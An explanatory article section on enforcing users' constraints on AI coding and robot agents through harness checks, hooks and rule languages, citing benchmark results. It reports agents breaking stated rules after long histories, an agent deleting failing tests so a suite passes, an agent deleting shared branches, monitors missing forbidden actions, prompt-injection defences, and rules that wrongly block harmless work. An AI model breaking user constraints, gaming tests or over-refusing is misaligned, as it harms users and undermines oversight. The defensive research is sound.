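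Anthropic's default summary prompt for developers, as Wang and colleagues reproduce it from the October 2026 documentation, doesn't mention constraints. OpenClaw's and OpenCode's prompts explicitly include a section for them, called "Constraints & Preferences". Even so, only 5 of the 20 summaries in the inbox experiment, which used OpenClaw's prompt, kept the user's instruction.

Frameworks for building agents make a similar distinction. Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages during compaction, according to documentation that Chen cites, but this doesn't protect a rule in an ordinary user message. When Chen put his workplace rules through LangMem, a summarisation tool from LangChain, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke them in 95% of 20 sessions and GLM-5.1 in 70%. With a component of Microsoft's older AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke them every time.

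A rule in CLAUDE.md can also cause problems when the user changes her mind. If the shop developer allows the agent to fix rounding.py but says so only in the chat, the next summary may omit her permission, while the harness reloads the original prohibition from the file.

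## Enforcing constraints outside the model

The shop developer can tell her agent not to touch the payments module, or she can set up the harness so that an edit to payments never runs. An instruction, even one in CLAUDE.md, works only if the model follows it at every step. With the harness, ordinary software blocks the edit, no matter how long the conversation has become or what the last summary left out. She can also let the agent work freely and compare the changed files with her rule afterwards, which reveals a violation but doesn't prevent it.

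### The path of one action

Suppose the refund test has failed and the agent decides to correct the rounding function. With a check in place, this happens:

1. The model produces a tool call, which consists of a tool name and its arguments. Here the tool edits files, and the arguments are the path payments/rounding.py and the new text.
2. The harness holds the call back and passes it to a checker.
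3. The checker compares the tool name and arguments with the stored rules. Claude Code looks first for a matching "deny" rule, then for "ask", then for "allow", and the first match decides, according to Anthropic.
4. The harness runs the call, blocks it, or asks the user for approval.
5. The result, or the reason for the refusal, goes into the text that the model sees next, and the agent continues from there.

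The check can be exact because a tool call has a fixed form. A few lines of code can determine whether a path lies inside the payments folder.

### Turning two sentences into rules

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, show how two ordinary instructions become rules of this kind:

| | "Never delete audit.log" | "Back up the file before deleting it" |
|---|---|---|
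| Call to watch for | Deleting audit.log | Deleting the file in question |
| What would permit it | Nothing | An earlier, successful backup of the same file |
| What the software does | Blocks the call | Makes the backup, checks again, then allows the deletion |

The first rule is a ban on one call with one target. The second is a condition on order. If the agent proposes to delete file $f$ at step $k$, the checker allows it only if

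$$\text{a backup of } f \text{ succeeded at some step } j < k.$$

Even a simple sentence can lose some of its meaning when it is turned into a formula. A backup of a different file doesn't satisfy this formula, but a three-hour-old backup does, even if the file has changed since, and the user would probably object to that.

### Rules overlooked when a task resumes

GHOST stands for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns". To measure it, Shen and colleagues built 103 scenarios involving email, files, finance, calendars, devices, network requests and scripts. In one, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. After 84 messages of small talk about subjects such as Kyoto's literature and Bauhaus architecture, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file.

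Each scenario has four versions. The history is short or long, and the final request either repeats the rule or doesn't. Programs check whether the agent finished the task, whether it made its calls in the required order, and whether the end state is safe. These are the results for GPT-5.5, averaged over five runs:

| History | Final request repeats the rule | Finished safely | Finished but broke the rule |
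|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Short | No | 90.3% | 1.0% |
| Long | Yes | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| Long | No | 76.3% | 12.4% |

Neither the long history nor the missing reminder did any harm on its own. Violations became common only when the two came together.

Shen and colleagues count a GHOST event when an agent finishes a long version safely with the reminder but breaks the rule in the matching version without it. This happened in 11.5% of matched pairs for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). Across the seven models they tested, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

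The long histories contain only about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than in sessions that trigger a compaction, so the agents still had the rule in context when they broke it. All 103 rules govern the order of actions, as the backup rule does, so the experiment didn't test the audit.log ban, which is only a worked example.

### What STAR-Guard changes

The same paper proposes a guard called STAR-Guard. A model turns each constraint into a stored rule when the user first states it, much like the tracker described earlier. When a task resumes, a model selects the rules that apply and the guard adds them to the user's request. Ordinary code then checks each call that the agent proposes. The table shows results for the long histories without a reminder, first without and then with the guard:

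| Model | Finished safely | Finished but broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% → 94.0% | 12.4% → 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.9% → 85.4% | 9.7% → 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 76.7% → 86.6% | 9.5% → 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.0% → 81.2% | 31.1% → 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5% → 10.7% | 25.0% → 7.2% |

GPT-5.5 left fewer tasks unfinished with the guard (6.0%) than without it (11.3%), probably because the guard can repair violations of an order rule. If the agent forgets the backup, the guard makes one and lets the deletion go ahead. When a call would violate "never delete audit.log" or the payments rule, the guard can only block it, so the gain in finished tasks may not carry over to prohibitions.

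GPT-5.5 committed no violations in 103 scenarios, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 2.9% by the formula used earlier for the office agents.

Shen and colleagues tested the parts of the guard separately on Qwen3.5-4B. A general reminder to follow earlier requirements lowered violations only from 31.1% to 28.0%. Restating the specific rule lowered them to 4.3%, and the check alone lowered them to 2.1%. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the right rule, whether the guard then restates it or checks against it.

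With the full guard, Qwen3.5-4B broke the rule in exactly two of the 103 scenarios in each of the five runs. If the model forgot at random, that count would probably vary more. The guard may have failed to store or select the right rule in the same two scenarios every time, so the agent had to follow the rule without the guard's help.

Shen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding a check to the reminder. If the chance of breaking a rule never falls below some fixed positive value, an agent with endless opportunities will eventually break it with probability 1. This need not happen if the chance keeps shrinking. With independent chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent would have about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule:

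$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right) \approx 0.29.$$

Reminding the model of a constraint makes each violation less likely, but there is no reason to expect the chance to keep shrinking. A check can reduce it to zero for the calls it covers, provided that software has noticed the constraint, stored it correctly, selected it at the right time and matched it to the right file. If each of these four steps works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the checker has the right rule in about 96% of cases.

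### Permission settings and hooks

Users of coding agents can already set up some of this by hand. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule can hide a whole tool from the model or block only calls that match a pattern. The shop developer would want the second kind, because her agent needs to edit files outside payments.

For anything more complicated, she can write a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. In an example from Anthropic, a hook reads each proposed deletion command and blocks the dangerous ones, giving a short reason. Anthropic lists one event before a tool call, when a hook can block the call, and another after the call has succeeded. A hook that runs after the call could report an edit to payments but not prevent it. According to *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a hook can make the permission settings stricter but can't loosen a "deny" rule.

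The developer has to set up these rules before she leaves for her meeting. According to Anthropic, mentioning payments only in the chat does not change Claude Code's permission settings.

### Rule languages

Researchers have designed small languages for writing such rules. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is an agent's proposed money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make the model reconsider. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents ran for about 10 to 25 seconds per task, so speed isn't an obstacle.

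*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that no rule allows, whereas AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies. Blocking by default protects against dangers nobody thought to list, but it requires a list of everything the task needs. Progent has a language model write this list from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more.

A model that writes the rules could also weaken them by mistake, so Progent compares each revision with the current version. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

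$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

meaning that it allows nothing new. Any other revision needs approval. In the shop, an additional ban on editing the basket code would take effect at once. Permission to fix rounding.py would enlarge the set, so the software would hold it until the developer confirmed it. Only 6% of revisions in one set of tests needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email or web page to redirect the agent. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many of their real tasks as before. A coarser defence, which removed whole tools that a task didn't seem to need, stopped fewer attacks and left more tasks incomplete. These results show that rules about individual calls can be strict and usable, but they don't measure how well Progent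 would preserve a user's own constraint. A later assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

### An obstacle outside the conversation

SafeHarness, the robot software described earlier, applies the same idea to movement. It stores the obstacle's position as a box outside the conversation, so the constraint doesn't depend on the model using an instruction from hundreds of steps earlier. It rejects any route on which the gripper or the object it holds would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle, or less than 5 cm above it. The model then has to propose another route.

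Xu and colleagues tested the two parts of the software separately with GPT-6 Astra. The route check alone raised the share of runs without a collision from 34.4% to 80.0%, and the safer choice of grip alone raised it to 49.4%. The two together still don't prevent every collision, because the software works from approximate measurements of the scene and a route can pass the check but still fail.

The paper also compares SafeHarness with AEGIS, an older safety layer for a different robot model. AEGIS can correct or veto a movement but can't plan a new route. On the longest tasks, it raised the share of runs without a collision from 16.5% to 59.8%, but the share of successful runs fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. It improved both measures on the other three groups of tasks, so vetoes don't always lower the success rate. But an agent that has to stop repeatedly needs another way to finish the task.

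A refusal message can give the agent a fallback. Progent's standard message includes the reason for the refusal and a request to try other tools or arguments. That suits an agent distracted by a planted email. For the payments rule, the message should instead include the fallback suggested earlier, which is to leave the test failing and report it.

### Checking the finished work

The harness can also run checks when the agent declares the task complete. AgentSpec has a trigger for this moment, and Claude Code users can write a hook for it. For the shop, let $C$ be the set of files that changed and $P$ the files in the payments module. The first check is that

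$$C \cap P = \varnothing.$$

A second check could confirm that the suite still has at least 240 tests. That would catch the agent that deleted the nine failing tests, though the check would also fail if the agent had merged two duplicates for good reason.

These checks, like OneDayAgent's final check described earlier, suit requirements better than prohibitions. They can also miss a breach that leaves no trace in the final files. Shen and colleagues therefore examine both the calls and the end state, so an agent that skips a required step fails even if it repairs the result later.

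Comparing the work with the whole request is harder. The harness could give a second model the developer's original words and the list of changes, and ask whether each change serves the request. This would probably catch the rewritten basket code, but it might miss the agent that only reformatted the files, because the second model could also interpret "clean up" as "tidy". There is little evidence that such comparisons help, since OneDayAgent's check rarely led to repairs.

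### Conditions without an exact test

The instruction "Keep the change small" has no natural threshold. The developer could set a limit of 50 lines, but nine proper repairs might need 80, and a three-line edit to the wrong function would pass the check. "Do not alter the tone" is harder to enforce this way because there is nothing to count.

For conditions like these, the harness can use a model to judge whether they are met. Anthropic offers hooks that do this, and Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to review tool calls before they run. A model can handle vaguer conditions than a fixed rule can, but it can also judge that a condition is met when it isn't, or that it isn't met when it is.

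besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports Anthropic's own test results for auto mode. The reviewer wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

It did much worse in a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 115 of 142 forbidden actions (81.0%) and stopped 22 of 111 permitted ones (19.8%). The payments rule is closer to this test than to everyday requests, at least when the function to be fixed is in a shared folder next to the module.

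### Rules that misread the sentence

A model can also misunderstand the user when it translates an instruction into an exact rule, and the checker then enforces the wrong rule exactly as written. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for a household robot. It turned "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant, although "to prevent unsafe results" suggests a narrower ban. In a driving test, the model applied a bad-weather speed limit only to the fast lane.

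The paper doesn't make clear how often this happened with the robot. It reports a precision of 95.56% (the share of stopped tasks that were dangerous) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of dangerous tasks that the rules stopped), but it also describes 95.56% as the share of dangerous tasks stopped. The rules may therefore have missed about 4% of the dangerous tasks or about 29%.

AgentSpec lets users review a generated rule before it takes effect. This helps only if they can tell what the rule covers. The shop developer would see from the description "Blocks edits to files in payments/" that the shared folder is unprotected, but might miss this in a page of code.

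### Legitimate work that the rules block

Even hand-written rules stop some harmless actions. In the code tests for AgentSpec, the researchers inspected every program that a rule had flagged. Their counts add up to 58 programs judged harmless out of 333 (17%). All 58 came from four of the 25 types of risk, and every flagged program in those four types was harmless, so these rules described the wrong thing rather than being slightly too sensitive.

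The available rates of wrongful blocking measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| AgentSpec, programs | 17% of flagged programs were harmless |
| Auto mode, real requests | Wrongly flagged 0.4% |
| Auto mode, stress test | Stopped 19.8% of permitted actions |

Auto mode wrongly refuses 0.4% of calls, so an agent that makes sixty calls per task would face at least one wrongful refusal in about 21% of tasks if the errors were independent. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's team reports that roughly 10% of its sessions contained a refusal, including justified ones.

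Shen and colleagues' scenarios are a weak test of wrongful blocking because the user's rule still applies in all of them. A fuller test would include rules the user has withdrawn and files that only resemble the protected one.

### A permitted action can still be the wrong one

When an agent misreads its goal and is about to do something destructive, enforcement can limit the damage. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are shared versions of a project. A rule requiring approval for such deletions would have given someone a chance to notice the mistake.

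Most misreadings don't involve a forbidden action, though. The agent that built infinite scroll when the developer had asked for pagination edited only files it was allowed to edit. In the shop, a perfectly enforced payments rule would stop the correction to the rounding function but allow the agent to reformat every test or rewrite the basket code. The rule could even make the agent more likely to delete the refund test, if that test can't pass without a change to payments and the agent takes "clean" to mean "all tests pass".
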